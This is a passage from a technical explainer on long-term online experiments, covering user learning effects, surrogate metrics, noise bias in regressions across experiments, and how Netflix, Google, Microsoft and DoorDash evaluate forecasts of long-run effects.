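The immediate effect is 11.8 − 10.0 = +1.8 clicks and the learned effect is 11.1 − 11.8 = −0.7, for a total of +1.1. If Google then returned everyone to the usual number of ads, the former treatment group might make 9.4 clicks against the control group's 10.0. This difference is the post-period measurement of the same learning, which reduced users' willingness to click by about 6%.

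Hohnhold and colleagues plotted ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. A curve of this kind is

$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\beta t})$$

where $L(t)$ is the learned effect after $t$ days, $L_\infty$ is its final level and $\beta$ is the learning rate. A single learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well, which matters because analysts who know the rate can estimate the final level before users reach it. If the curve is 80% complete on day 90 and the learned effect is then −4%, the final level is −5%. This works only if the next change has the same learning rate, and Google's effects don't always settle on schedule. Sigerson and colleagues quote its finding that on mobile phones the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

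Google used these long studies to build a model that predicts learning from short-term measurements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that learning depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they lead to. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, although a short test would have favored showing more ads. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

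### Estimating learning from an ordinary test

Few teams can set up a fresh treatment group every day. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a method that Microsoft uses on ordinary two-group tests. It subtracts the change in the control group since the first period from the change in the treatment group:

$$\hat\delta_t = (T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1)$$

$T^t$ and $C^t$ are the treatment and control averages in period $t$. If the treatment group goes from 10.5 clicks in week one to 9.9 in week four, while the control group goes from 10.0 to 9.8, the estimate is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. The effect has shrunk from 0.5 clicks to 0.1.

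Sadeghi and colleagues compared this subtraction with a design that starts a new treatment group in each period, which splits users into many small groups. They used both methods to estimate how fast an effect faded in a 14-day simulation, where the true rate was 0.33. The standard error was 0.05 for the subtraction and 2.1 for the staggered groups. However, the simulation favours the subtraction because the simulated effect changed only through learning. If a treatment works better in December because of the season, the subtraction includes that change in its estimate of learning. Comparing new and long-exposed users on the same day avoids this error.

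One example from Microsoft uses the term "learning" loosely. After an update, an application showed the treatment group a special page about the changes instead of the regular page the first time they opened it. Views of the regular page were down 5.1% over the first three days, but only 1.2% by week three, which was indistinguishable from zero. Sadeghi and colleagues classify this as user learning. But the special page appeared only once, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

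### The usual shapes of an effect over time

Novelty effects are large at first and then fade. On the msn.com homepage, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase in clicks on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people kept pressing the button because they expected their usual website, and tried the button next to it to see whether it was broken too. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users.

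An effect can shrink considerably and still be worth having. Pinterest tested badges, the small numbers on an app's icon that signal unread notifications, for more than a year. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began and by 2.5% in the long run. An autosurrogate based on the early result would have overestimated the lasting gain by a factor of 2.8, but would have led to the right decision unless badges had drawbacks that outweighed that gain. The Japanese post *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024) quotes a former Pinterest engineer's account that badges turned people who would have become marginal or dormant users into casual or core ones, which is more than a brief effect of curiosity.

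The workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how much they matter. One platform discards the first few days of data, while other participants thought that novelty rarely changes a decision.

Other effects start small and grow, as with Pandora's advertisements. YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for over four months, and the increase in daily viewers grew over time. Effects on retention typically grow this way. Participants in the workshop reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes around one month to grow to half its long-run size, a period they called its "half-life".

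If such an effect starts at zero and follows Google's curve, it reaches 15% of its final size by day 7 and 88% by day 90. Its average over a seven-day test is about 8% of its final size. A change that will eventually add 0.2 points to daily activity would therefore add about 0.015 points during the test, which almost no experiment could detect.

### How many users a long test needs

A common rule for the number of users in each group is

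$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome between users and $\Delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 16 gives an 80% chance of finding that effect at the usual 5% significance level. (The exact figure is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7.)

For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the retention rate. With 50% retention, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To detect a change of 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002, the company needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.002² = 1,000,000 users in each group. Waiting longer doesn't reduce this number, because each user still supplies only one yes or no at month six.

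A small holdout needs somewhat fewer users than the rule suggests, because when nearly everyone else has the feature, almost all the noise comes from the holdout. It then needs just over 500,000 users, or about 5% of a platform with 10 million. A 1% holdout could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 points or more.

Validating a surrogate takes more users than detecting an effect. With a million users in each group, the 95% interval is about ±0.14 points. If the measured effect is 0.2, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 are both compatible with it. The company needs nearly eight million users in each group to narrow the interval to ±0.05. A single long test of a typical small change can therefore show that a forecast is badly wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether a forecast is moderately wrong.

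### What spoils a long experiment

Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that the results may reflect flaws in the experiment more than the true difference between the groups. For example, many websites recognize visitors by cookies, which are small files stored in the browser. Someone who deletes the cookie returns as a new user and may be assigned to the other group.

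Suppose 40% of people have new cookies by month six and half of those have switched groups. Then 20% of the people in each group have mostly experienced the other group's version. If the learned effect depends on which version people experienced most, the measured effect is 80% − 20% = 60% of the true one, and the drop looks like a novelty effect wearing off. A company can check how many of the original identifiers are still active, and restrict the analysis to users who joined at the start.

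That restriction leaves only the people who keep their cookies, who may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain Google's results, partly because stronger treatments had stronger effects, and partly because there is no obvious reason for ad quality to predict a bias in cookies.

If a treatment drives users away permanently, the average among those who remain can be misleading. Suppose 50 heavy users each listen for 10 hours and 50 light users each listen for 2, so the average is 6 hours. If a change drives away half of the light users, the average among the remaining 75 rises to 7.3 hours, although total listening has fallen from 600 hours to 550. A noticeable difference in the number of active users between groups that started out equal is a warning sign. Keeping everyone in the analysis and counting those who have left as zero includes the lost listening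 in the average.

Short tests over-represent very active users, and the same problem can create false trends in long ones. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, calculate that under a simple model of how often people visit, the resulting bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves it. They use this pattern to correct the estimate:

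$$\hat a = k\,h(k) - (k-1)\,h(k-1)$$

Here $h(k)$ is the estimated effect from $k$ days of data. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the bias from 0.022 to −0.002. But it assumes the treatment doesn't change how often people visit, so it's unsuitable for measuring changes in retention, which is often the purpose of long experiments.

The false trend appears when analysts plot the effect against the number of days each person has used the product. Only the most active users reach a high number of days, so if the treatment affects them differently, the curve slopes even though nobody's response has changed. Analysts can avoid this by following one fixed set of users over calendar time.

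Events like Christmas affect both groups, so seasons matter mainly when the treatment's effect is itself seasonal. For example, the effect of a gift guide tested from October to January will appear to grow and then fade. Repeating the test at another time of year would reveal the pattern. So would a fresh daily group like Google's, because the effect on newly exposed users would rise and fall too.

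The product also keeps changing during the test. Sigerson and colleagues describe redesigns that a company refines throughout a long experiment, and algorithms that change automatically as they retrain on new data. The six-month result then reflects a sequence of versions and may not apply to the last one, which users will have. If the effect jumps on the date of a release, the revision is the likely cause. A short test of each major revision helps show how much it contributed, but separating the long-run effects of individual revisions is still an open problem.

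Finally, Sigerson and colleagues note that teams stop obviously harmful changes early, so companies have more evidence about forecasts of gains than about forecasts of losses and have to assume that a surrogate works equally well for both. A new change may also have a short-run effect far larger or smaller than any in the long experiments.

Keeping only the changes that test significantly positive can make a constant effect appear to fade. If a change has a true effect of 0.1 points and the test has a standard error of 0.1, the significantly positive estimates will average about 0.25. Later measurements on other users will average 0.1, so 60% of the effect will seem to have vanished. Companies can avoid this error by measuring the early effect again on people who weren't in the original test.

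### Choosing which changes to run long

A platform that runs thousands of tests a year might have room for a dozen long ones. The evidence above suggests choosing them roughly as follows.

1. Sort the changes the surrogate will have to judge into kinds, such as notifications, ranking and advertising, and aim for at least one long test of each important kind. Most participants in the workshop thought that a surrogate works only for changes similar to those used to test it.
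2. Leave out bug fixes and most infrastructure work, since holding these back costs more than it teaches. If a feature works only when colleagues or friends also have it, hold out whole organizations or groups, as Statsig advises.
3. Look for signs that the effect is still moving. Microsoft's subtraction method can screen ordinary tests for this, and Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend extending those where it finds a significant trend. Changes to advertising deserve a place even without a visible trend, as do new products and anything aimed at retention or rare purchases, because short-run results are least reliable there.
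4. Calculate whether the available group is large enough to detect an error that would change a decision. If it isn't, give the place to a change with a larger expected effect, or hold out several similar changes together.
5. Fill a few of the places by lottery before anyone has seen the short-run results, and keep those tests running even if the results are dull or mildly negative. Seriously harmful changes still have to stop, but the company should record them so that it knows what is missing from its evidence.
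6. Before each test starts, write down the surrogate's forecast rule, the exact long-run outcome and the weeks in which to measure it. Otherwise a team that dislikes the answer at month six can find a better one at month five.

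## Learning a surrogate from past experiments

A company with a few dozen finished long tests can use them to build a surrogate as well as to check one. Using each test as one data point, it can fit a line that predicts a change's effect on retention at month six from its effect on clicks in week one. This is called an effect-on-effect regression, and it can forecast the long-run effect of a new change. The practitioners convened by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that a company with enough tests should prefer this method to an index fitted to users' ordinary behaviour.

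The main reason is confounding. When a company compares users, free time makes clicks look more valuable than they are. Random assignment balances it between the groups in a test, so free time can't explain a real difference between them. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the slope would be positive across users but negative across changes. People who click more may also buy more, but changes that attract clicks through clickbait can reduce purchases.

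The drawback is that the company needs at least as many long tests as the surrogate has components, because each component needs its own weight. Suppose the surrogate combines clicks and comments, and the only long test raised them by 0.5 and 0.2 and retention by 1 point. Weights of 2 and 0 fit this result exactly, and so do weights of 0 and 5. A second test that moved clicks and comments in different proportions would determine the weights if the company knew the effects exactly. It has only noisy estimates, so in practice it needs many more tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that many organizations have too few relevant long tests and have to use an observational index or a simple autosurrogate instead.

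Some changes also affect retention in ways that don't go through the proxies. Bibaut and colleagues show that the slope can still recover the effect that goes through the proxies if the rest of the effect is unrelated to how much a change moves them. Clickbait violates this condition because the changes that add the most clicks probably also annoy users the most, so the slope mixes the two effects. The slope can still give good forecasts if future changes resemble past ones, since clicks gained through clickbait do go with lower retention.

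The forecasts fail when teams start optimizing for the proxy. One workshop participant described a team that finds a correlation between engagement at day 7 and at day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement at day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts engagement at day 60 as it did in the earlier tests.

### How noise can reverse the slope

If a treatment group happens to include a few more people with free time, the company will overestimate the effects on both clicks and retention, so the measurement errors are correlated. Most product changes have such small effects that these errors can account for most of the scatter in the plot.

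Suppose that across many tests, the true effects on a proxy have a variance of 1, and each extra unit of effect on the proxy goes with a long-run effect of −0.5. The noise in both estimates has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, so its covariance is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The fitted slope is the total covariance divided by the total variance of the proxy estimates:

$$\frac{-0.5 + 2}{1 + 4} = +0.3$$

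The company would conclude that changes that raise the proxy help in the long run, when they do harm. Adding more tests of the same size wouldn't correct this, since ten thousand tests would only estimate the same +0.3 more precisely. If the errors were uncorrelated, the slope would be −0.5/5 = −0.1, which is too close to zero but has the right sign.

The slope of +0.3 is a weighted average of the true slope, −0.5, and the slope of the noise, 2/4 = +0.5, with 80% of the weight on the noise. The noise comes from differences between individual users, so its slope is what the company would have found by comparing users within a group. In small tests, the noise therefore brings back the confounding that random assignment was supposed to remove.

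Bibaut and colleagues measured this at Netflix, using 96 treatment-control comparisons. They sampled one million users from each test and, separately, 15 million. At each sample size, they regressed the treatment effects on a long-term metric against those on a short-term metric. The slope was about 50% larger with one million users than with 15 million, although the treatments and their true effects were the same.

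Sigerson and colleagues describe a placebo test that a company can use to check its own data for this error. The company randomly shuffles the treatment labels among the users in each finished test and recalculates the "effects". Every true effect is now zero, so any relationship between the two sets of estimates comes from noise. In the example, the placebo points would have a slope of +0.5. If they are spread almost as widely as the real points, the real slope is mostly noise too. The company can also use the shuffled data to estimate the noise variance and covariance, and then use those estimates to correct the slope.

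### Correcting for the noise

The simplest remedy is to run larger tests, because the noise variance and covariance are inversely proportional to the number of users. But four times as many users would only bring the slope in the example to zero. Ten times as many would give −0.21, and a hundred times as many −0.46. Few platforms can put that many users in one test, because their tests have to share the same traffic.

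Netflix estimates the noise and subtracts it. The raw estimates have a covariance of 1.5 and a variance of 5. Subtracting the noise's covariance of 2 and variance of 4 gives a corrected slope of (1.5 − 2)/(5 − 4) = −0.5. In Netflix's data, this correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%, taking the corrected estimate from the full-size tests as the true value.

The subtraction has to be accurate when noise makes up most of the variance. Underestimating the noise by 10% gives the company a slope of −0.21, and overestimating it by 10% gives −1.17. Bibaut and colleagues think the noise is usually easy to estimate well, because the correlations between metrics are stable from test to test and a company can calculate them from its entire user base. If the noise varies between tests, they suggest a "jackknife", which pairs each user's data with the effect estimated from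 everyone else in the same test. No user's noise is then multiplied by itself, so the bias disappears. But this requires processing every test's user-level data, which may be too much computation for a large platform.

Another method, limited information maximum likelihood, was more precise than subtraction in simulations as long as the proxies carried the whole effect of each change. When the changes also affected the outcome directly, it could be extremely biased, whereas subtraction still recovered the part of the effect that went through the proxies. Subtraction seems the safer choice, since few platforms can be confident that their proxies carry the whole effect. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used these methods to build a new proxy, and adopted it after checking the launch decisions based on it against 123 past tests.

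Economists would call the past tests instrumental variables, because random assignment to a product change affects the proxy but is unrelated to the confounders. The naive regression is equivalent to two-stage least squares, a standard instrumental-variable method that is known to be biased when there are many weak instruments. One response is to rely on the strongest tests, as Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017) do in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*. Suppose 90% of the tests in the example had no effect, and the true effects in the other 10% had a variance of 10. A regression on those 10% alone would give (−5 + 2)/(10 + 4) = −0.21, compared with +0.3 for all the tests. But as Sigerson and colleagues point out, the line then depends entirely on outliers. If the relationship is curved, the line may be wrong for ordinary changes.

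Meta also uses its experiments as instruments. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Day and others, in which the company builds a model to predict the long-run effects of new experiments. The model is "regularized", meaning that it penalizes complexity, such as large weights. This lets Meta fit more components than the number of tests would otherwise allow, but it adds some bias. For surrogates that aren't a simple weighted sum, *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the jackknife to curved relationships. A straight line is often good enough, though, because most product changes move users only a short way along the curve.

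Empirical Bayes methods model the true effects and the noise together. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) assume that the true effects in all tests come from one multivariate normal distribution. They estimate its variances and correlations from the observed effects and the known noise in each test. This follows the same logic as Netflix's subtraction, but gives larger tests more weight. In a simulated example, the true effects on the proxy and the outcome had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. The raw estimates would have a correlation of about 0.53, so the proxy would look far better than it was. The example is only somewhat exaggerated. In the real tests they studied, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term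 outcome.

### Splitting each experiment in two

A company can also remove the bias without estimating the noise. It randomly splits the users in each test into two halves and estimates the effects separately in each. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the errors are independent because they come from different people.

In the example, each half has twice the noise of the full test, a variance of 8 instead of 4. The company calculates two covariances across tests, always pairing an estimate from A with one from B:

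- The covariance between the proxy effect in A and the long-run effect in B is −0.5, since only the true effects have anything in common.
- The covariance between the proxy effect in A and the proxy effect in B is 1, the variance of the true effects.

The ratio is −0.5/1 = −0.5, the true slope. An easy mistake is to run an ordinary regression of B's long-run effects on A's proxy effects. This divides by the variance of the estimates in A, which includes their noise, and gives −0.5/(1 + 8) = −0.06. That slope has the right sign but is a ninth of the true size.

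Splitting and subtraction both remove the bias, but their estimates are still noisy when there are few tests. If the effects and noise are normally distributed, the estimated variance of the true proxy effects is 1 on average, but with 100 tests its standard error is about 0.7 for subtraction and 0.9 for a single split. The company would be dividing by an estimate that may well be close to zero, or even negative. With 5,000 tests, the standard error for subtraction falls to 0.1. Platforms that run thousands of short tests a year can collect that many for outcomes they observe within weeks, but hardly any will have 5,000 six-month tests.

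The correction matters less when the noise is small. Chou split 15 Netflix tests this way and found that the cross-half slope was close to the raw one. In those tests, treatment effects on the proxy, which he calls clicks, varied about 12 times as much as their standard error, compared with only about 1.1 times in the example above.

Even a correct slope can give bad forecasts if the company applies it to a noisy new test. Suppose a new test of the usual size shows a proxy effect of +2. On average, only a fifth of that is real, because true effects account for a fifth of the variance in the estimates. The best forecast of the long-run effect is 2 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.2, but multiplying the raw estimate by the slope gives −1. In a much larger test, where there is little noise, −1 would be about right.

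### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

The amount of noise also affects which proxy a company should use. Metrics that respond quickly and clearly to product changes tend to be less closely related to the long-run outcome. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found this trade-off between sensitivity and alignment in practice. For example, clicks respond to almost any product change, while return visits are harder to change but more closely related to retention.

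Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two considerations in one measure, "proxy quality". This is the correlation between the proxy effect that a company will observe, $\hat\Delta^P$, and the true long-run effect, $\Delta^N$:

$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N, \hat\Delta^P) = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance}/\operatorname{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

The numerator is the alignment between the true effects. The denominator lowers the ratio for proxies whose noise is large compared with the true effects on them. Suppose the alignment is 0.9 for return visits and 0.6 for clicks. Suppose also that in a test with a million users, the noise variance is 8 times the variance of the true effects for return visits and half the variance of the true effects for clicks.

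| Users in the test | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 100 million | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the smallest test, and return visits in the two larger ones. A company can also combine several proxies, choosing the weights that give the highest quality for a test of a given size. The math is the same as for choosing investments with the best ratio of return to risk. Two proxies that carry the same information don't both get large weights, just as an investor avoids holding two stocks that rise and fall together. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that they could predict the noise well from the number of users alone. A company can therefore fix the weights before a test begins, which prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the result.

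They tried this on 307 tests of a recommendation system, fitting the weights on part of the data and evaluating them on the rest. One of their three original proxies gave a significant result in 37% of tests and another in only 6%, but the second proxy's significant results agreed much better with the long-run metric. The combined proxy had a quality score of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single proxy and 0.279 for an earlier method that used the same weights in every test.

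A quality of 0.302 isn't high. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a proxy with quality $\rho$ has the same sign as the true long-run effect with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 60% for 0.302 and 59% for the earlier method's 0.279. These figures cover all tests, including the many in which the true effect is so small that a wrong sign hardly matters, and a company wouldn't normally launch a change based on an insignificant result. Still, adjusting the weights to the size of the test improved an existing combination only slightly.

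Chou considers companies that observe their main outcome during the test, but too noisily to rely on it alone. His solution is to blend the estimated effects on the proxy and the main outcome, $a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y$. He chooses the weight $a$ to maximize the total true gain from launches:

$$R(a) = E\big[\,Y \cdot \mathbf{1}\{a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y \text{ is significantly above zero}\}\,\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true effect on the main outcome, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a change that the company launches and 0 otherwise. Unless the tests are very small, the best weights are approximately proportional to

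$$\left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the true effects, $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the noise per user, $n$ is the number of users in each group and $z$ is the threshold for significance. $\Gamma$ contains the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the main outcome. As $n$ grows, the noise term vanishes and all the weight moves to the main outcome.

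Chou applied this to the 15 Netflix tests, which had 50 treatment groups in all. The main outcome was a metric he calls plays. About 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. With fewer than about two million users per group, the best blend is all clicks. At the typical size of five million, it is 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it is about 90% plays. At sizes where the blend includes both metrics, it had a higher expected gain than either metric alone. That was nearly guaranteed, because the same estimated covariances determined both the weights and the expected gains. More surprisingly, clicks alone did better than plays alone even with 25 million users per group.

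Chou's simulations also show that a company relying only on a proxy is more likely to launch a change with no effect on the main outcome when the test is larger. Larger tests are better at detecting effects on the proxy, including effects unrelated to the main outcome. The blend avoids most of these mistaken launches by giving more weight to the main outcome as tests get larger. A company with a poor proxy should therefore run fewer, larger tests, while one with an excellent proxy can run many small ones.

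### Pooling a stock of past experiments

*Many Hands Make Light Work*, published in October 2026, uses a company's whole stock of finished long tests to forecast the effect of a new one. It needs only the average effect on each day, so an analysis takes seconds or minutes, compared with hours or days for user-level data. The method, Experiment Reservoir Surrogate, has three steps:

1. Compare the new test's daily effects so far with the early effects in each past test, and pick out the past tests with the most similar pattern.
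2. Among these tests, regress the long-run effect on the early daily effects.
3. Apply the fitted formula to the new test.

This doesn't require the surrogacy assumption, because the regression predicts the long-run effect without first predicting outcomes for users in each group. The two approaches can give different forecasts when effects and outcomes change differently over time. Suppose customers' average orders on day 20 carry over almost fully to day 55, while a typical treatment effect shrinks by half. If the effect is 1.0 on day 20, a model of average orders would forecast an effect close to 1.0 on day 55, but a model of effects would forecast 0.5. In 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, effects and outcomes followed significantly different trends.

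The method has assumptions of its own. All the experiments, including the new one, must be draws from a common population, although matching means that they needn't all resemble each other. The argument for using only effects also assumes that the control group's outcome levels add nothing to the forecast:

$$E[\tau_T \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t_0}, m_1, \dots, m_{t_0}] = E[\tau_T \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t_0}]$$

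Here $\tau_t$ is the effect on day $t$, $m_t$ is the control group's average, $t_0$ is the last day of short-run data and $T$ is the day of the long-run outcome. A test on the DoorDash data found no significant evidence against this condition (p = 0.36), though it covered only linear relationships. For about 77% of the roughly 1,000 metrics in these experiments, the relationship between early and late effects differed significantly between the 50 closest matches and the rest, which is evidence in favour of matching.

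To evaluate the forecasts, the researchers put the experiments in chronological order, fitted the method to the first 50 to 140 of them and predicted the next 50. They used the effects on days 6 to 19 to forecast the effect on day 55. The errors were smaller than those of two methods that predict each group's average outcome and then take the difference. Testing on later experiments is realistic, because a company has to forecast the effects of changes that come after its data. But the researchers had no user-level data, so they couldn't compare their method with an actual surrogate index. Also, 55 days is well short of six months.

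A more serious concern is that the theory treats noise from individual users as negligible. The method regresses estimated effects on other estimated effects, so in small tests it can produce the same error that turned −0.5 into +0.3. Checking the forecasts against the measured effects on day 55 might not reveal this error. If a treatment group by chance gets customers who order more often, its orders will be too high on day 19 and probably still too high on day 55, so a forecast that carries the error forward will look accurate. Splitting the users in each test would also address this, with the early effects estimated from one half and the day-55 effects from the other.

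## Scoring a surrogate against long-run results

A company can test a surrogate before relying on it, whether it built the surrogate from user records or from past experiments. The test imitates the decisions that the surrogate will have to support:

1. Set aside some finished long experiments and leave them out of the data used to build the surrogate. Recent ones give the most realistic test.
2. Freeze the surrogate and the launch rule, including the weights, the number of days of data and the significance threshold.
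3. Forecast the long-run effect in each of these experiments, using only the data available on the day the company would have decided.
4. Compare the forecasts with the measured effects. Do the same for simple alternatives, such as the short-run effect on its own or a rule of never launching anything.

If the team changes the weights after seeing the comparison, it needs new experiments for the next comparison. It also needs more than one experiment. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an error of zero in one trial doesn't imply similar accuracy in others, so the index's success in Riverside County is weak evidence that it will work for the next job-training program.

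### What each score measures

This invented example has eight experiments, each large enough that noise in the long-run results is negligible. Effects are in percentage points of six-month retention. Each forecast has a 95% interval of ±0.25 points, and the company launches a change if the whole interval is above zero.

| Change | Forecast | Long-run effect | Launched? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
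| A | +0.8 | +0.5 | Yes |
| B | +0.6 | +0.6 | Yes |
| C | +0.5 | −0.9 | Yes |
| D | +0.4 | +0.2 | Yes |
| E | +0.1 | +0.3 | No |
| F | −0.1 | +0.1 | No |
| G | −0.2 | −0.3 | No |
| H | −0.5 | −0.1 | No |

The common scores give quite different impressions of this surrogate:

| Score | Question it answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias: the average of forecast minus effect | Are forecasts too high or too low on average? | +0.15 |
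| Root-mean-square error (RMSE): the square root of the average squared error | How large are the errors, with big ones counting most? | 0.54 |
| Interval coverage | How often do the 95% intervals contain the effect? | 5 of 8 |
| Correlation across experiments | Do changes with higher forecasts have higher effects? | 0.29 |
| Sign agreement | How often is the forecast on the right side of zero? | 6 of 8 |
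| Precision | How many of the launched changes were worth launching? | 3 of 4 |
| Recall | How many of the changes worth launching did the company launch? | 3 of 5 |
| Value lost | How much did wrong decisions cost? | 1.3 of 1.7 points |

The last score, which statisticians call regret, is the total from perfect decisions minus the total from the actual ones:

$$\text{value lost} = \sum_i \max(\tau_i, 0) \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ launched}} \tau_i$$

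where $\tau_i$ is the long-run effect of change $i$. Perfect decisions would have gained 1.7 points, and the company gained 0.4. Launching C cost 0.9 points, and missing E and F cost another 0.4. C also accounts for most of the RMSE, and without it the correlation would be 0.86. But sign agreement treats C and F as equally bad mistakes, although F's forecast was only 0.2 points off.

A poor surrogate can still score well on bias and correlation. Bias can be zero because large errors cancel. Correlation ignores scale, so it would stay the same if every forecast were ten times too large. RMSE is hard to judge alone because even the best surrogate will make some errors, as two changes with identical short-run effects can have different long-run effects. *Many Hands Make Light Work* therefore reports its RMSE at DoorDash as a percentage improvement over a simpler method.

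A surrogate can also do badly on one score and well on another. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* simulated the case in which a fifth of a treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate. The index's estimates were about 19% too low, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time. Another simulation followed a company through 200 small experiments, in 30% of which part of the effect bypassed the surrogate. The company lost about 40% of the achievable value when it used the index. Relying only on the fifth of users whose long-run outcomes were already known gave unbiased estimates and better intervals, but the company lost 77% of the value because so few effects reached significance.

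### Netflix's 200 tests

The study of 200 Netflix tests by Zhang and colleagues is the best-known evidence that short-term metrics lead to the right decisions. The tests had 1,098 test arms, the groups of users who see each version. The 14-day forecast and the 63-day effect led to the same statistical conclusion 95% of the time. Among changes with a significantly positive forecast, 79% also had a significantly positive 63-day effect (precision). The forecast was significantly positive for 65% of the changes that had a significantly positive 63-day effect (recall).

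Agreement is so much higher because most product changes have no significant effect, and agreement on those is easy. The table below, a reconstruction rather than Netflix's own data, shows how 1,000 comparisons could produce all three figures if every disagreement is about whether to launch.

| | 63-day result says launch | 63-day result says don't launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day forecast says launch | 63 | 17 |
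| 14-day forecast says don't launch | 34 | 886 |

The two methods agree in 949 cases out of 1,000. But a rule of never launching anything would agree with the 63-day result in 903 cases, or 90%, without using any data. Compared with that rule, the forecast reduces disagreements from 97 to 51, which is useful but less impressive than "95% agreement" sounds. If the 95% also counts disagreements about whether a change is significantly harmful, there must be fewer launch-worthy changes than in the table, and never launching would agree with the 63-day result even more often.

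*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* describes a "proxy score" that gives no credit for agreeing about changes without a significant long-run effect:

$$\text{proxy score} = \frac{\text{detections} - \text{mistakes}}{\text{experiments with a significant long-run effect}}$$

The score is the number of detections minus the number of mistakes, divided by the number of experiments with a significant long-run effect. A detection is a significant effect on the proxy in the same direction as the long-run effect, and a mistake is a significant effect in the opposite direction. If 20 experiments have a significant long-run effect, and the proxy has 12 detections and one mistake, the score is 11/20 = 0.55. A proxy that never shows a significant effect scores zero. The score is unstable when few long-run effects are significant, and it doesn't account for launches of changes that do nothing. Microsoft independently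 developed a similar measure.

Netflix's benchmark was also easier to match than a six-month outcome would be, because the 14 days used for the forecast make up 22% of the 63-day average. Suppose a change adds 1 point to the metric for two weeks and then stops working. Its average effect over 63 days is still +0.22 points, so the forecast has the right sign. The 63-day average turns negative only if the effect over the remaining seven weeks averages below −0.29 points.

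The forecast and the benchmark also come from the same users, so they share much of their noise. If their noise has a correlation of 0.8, they will have the same sign about 80% of the time even for changes that have no effect. Splitting the users in each test, as described earlier, avoids this.

On the other hand, noise in the 63-day result makes recall look worse than it is. Suppose a 63-day test has a 65% chance of detecting a typical worthwhile change. If Netflix repeated the tests on new users, only about 65% of the changes detected the first time would be detected again. Some of the 34 "missed" launches in the table may therefore be changes that reached significance by luck. It's hard to say whether this matters more than the overlap, but either way these figures measure agreement between two estimates, neither of which is the true effect.

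### Nine trials with outcomes up to 20 years later

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested how close the surrogate index comes to the actual size of the long-run effect in nine randomized trials in development economics. Long-run outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The trials covered cash transfers or grants in Colombia, Mexico, Sri Lanka and Uganda, school grants and an HIV course in Kenya, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, an anti-poverty program in India and an empowerment program for girls in Bangladesh.

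For each trial, the researchers first estimated the long-run effect by comparing the treatment and control groups. Then they trained an index on the control group and used it to forecast both groups' long-run outcomes from earlier survey rounds. Training on people from the same trial makes comparability much more plausible than training on records from elsewhere would, so the exercise mostly tests surrogacy.

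They tried five ways of fitting the index, each with and without characteristics recorded before the treatment. The lasso is a regression that drops weak predictors, and their own variant, the M-lasso, also keeps measurements that differ between the treatment and control groups. XGBoost combines many decision trees. The results cover 743 combinations of outcome, treatment and set of surrogates, in standard deviations of the outcome:

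| Method | Average bias | RMSE | Average bias with earlier characteristics | RMSE with earlier characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
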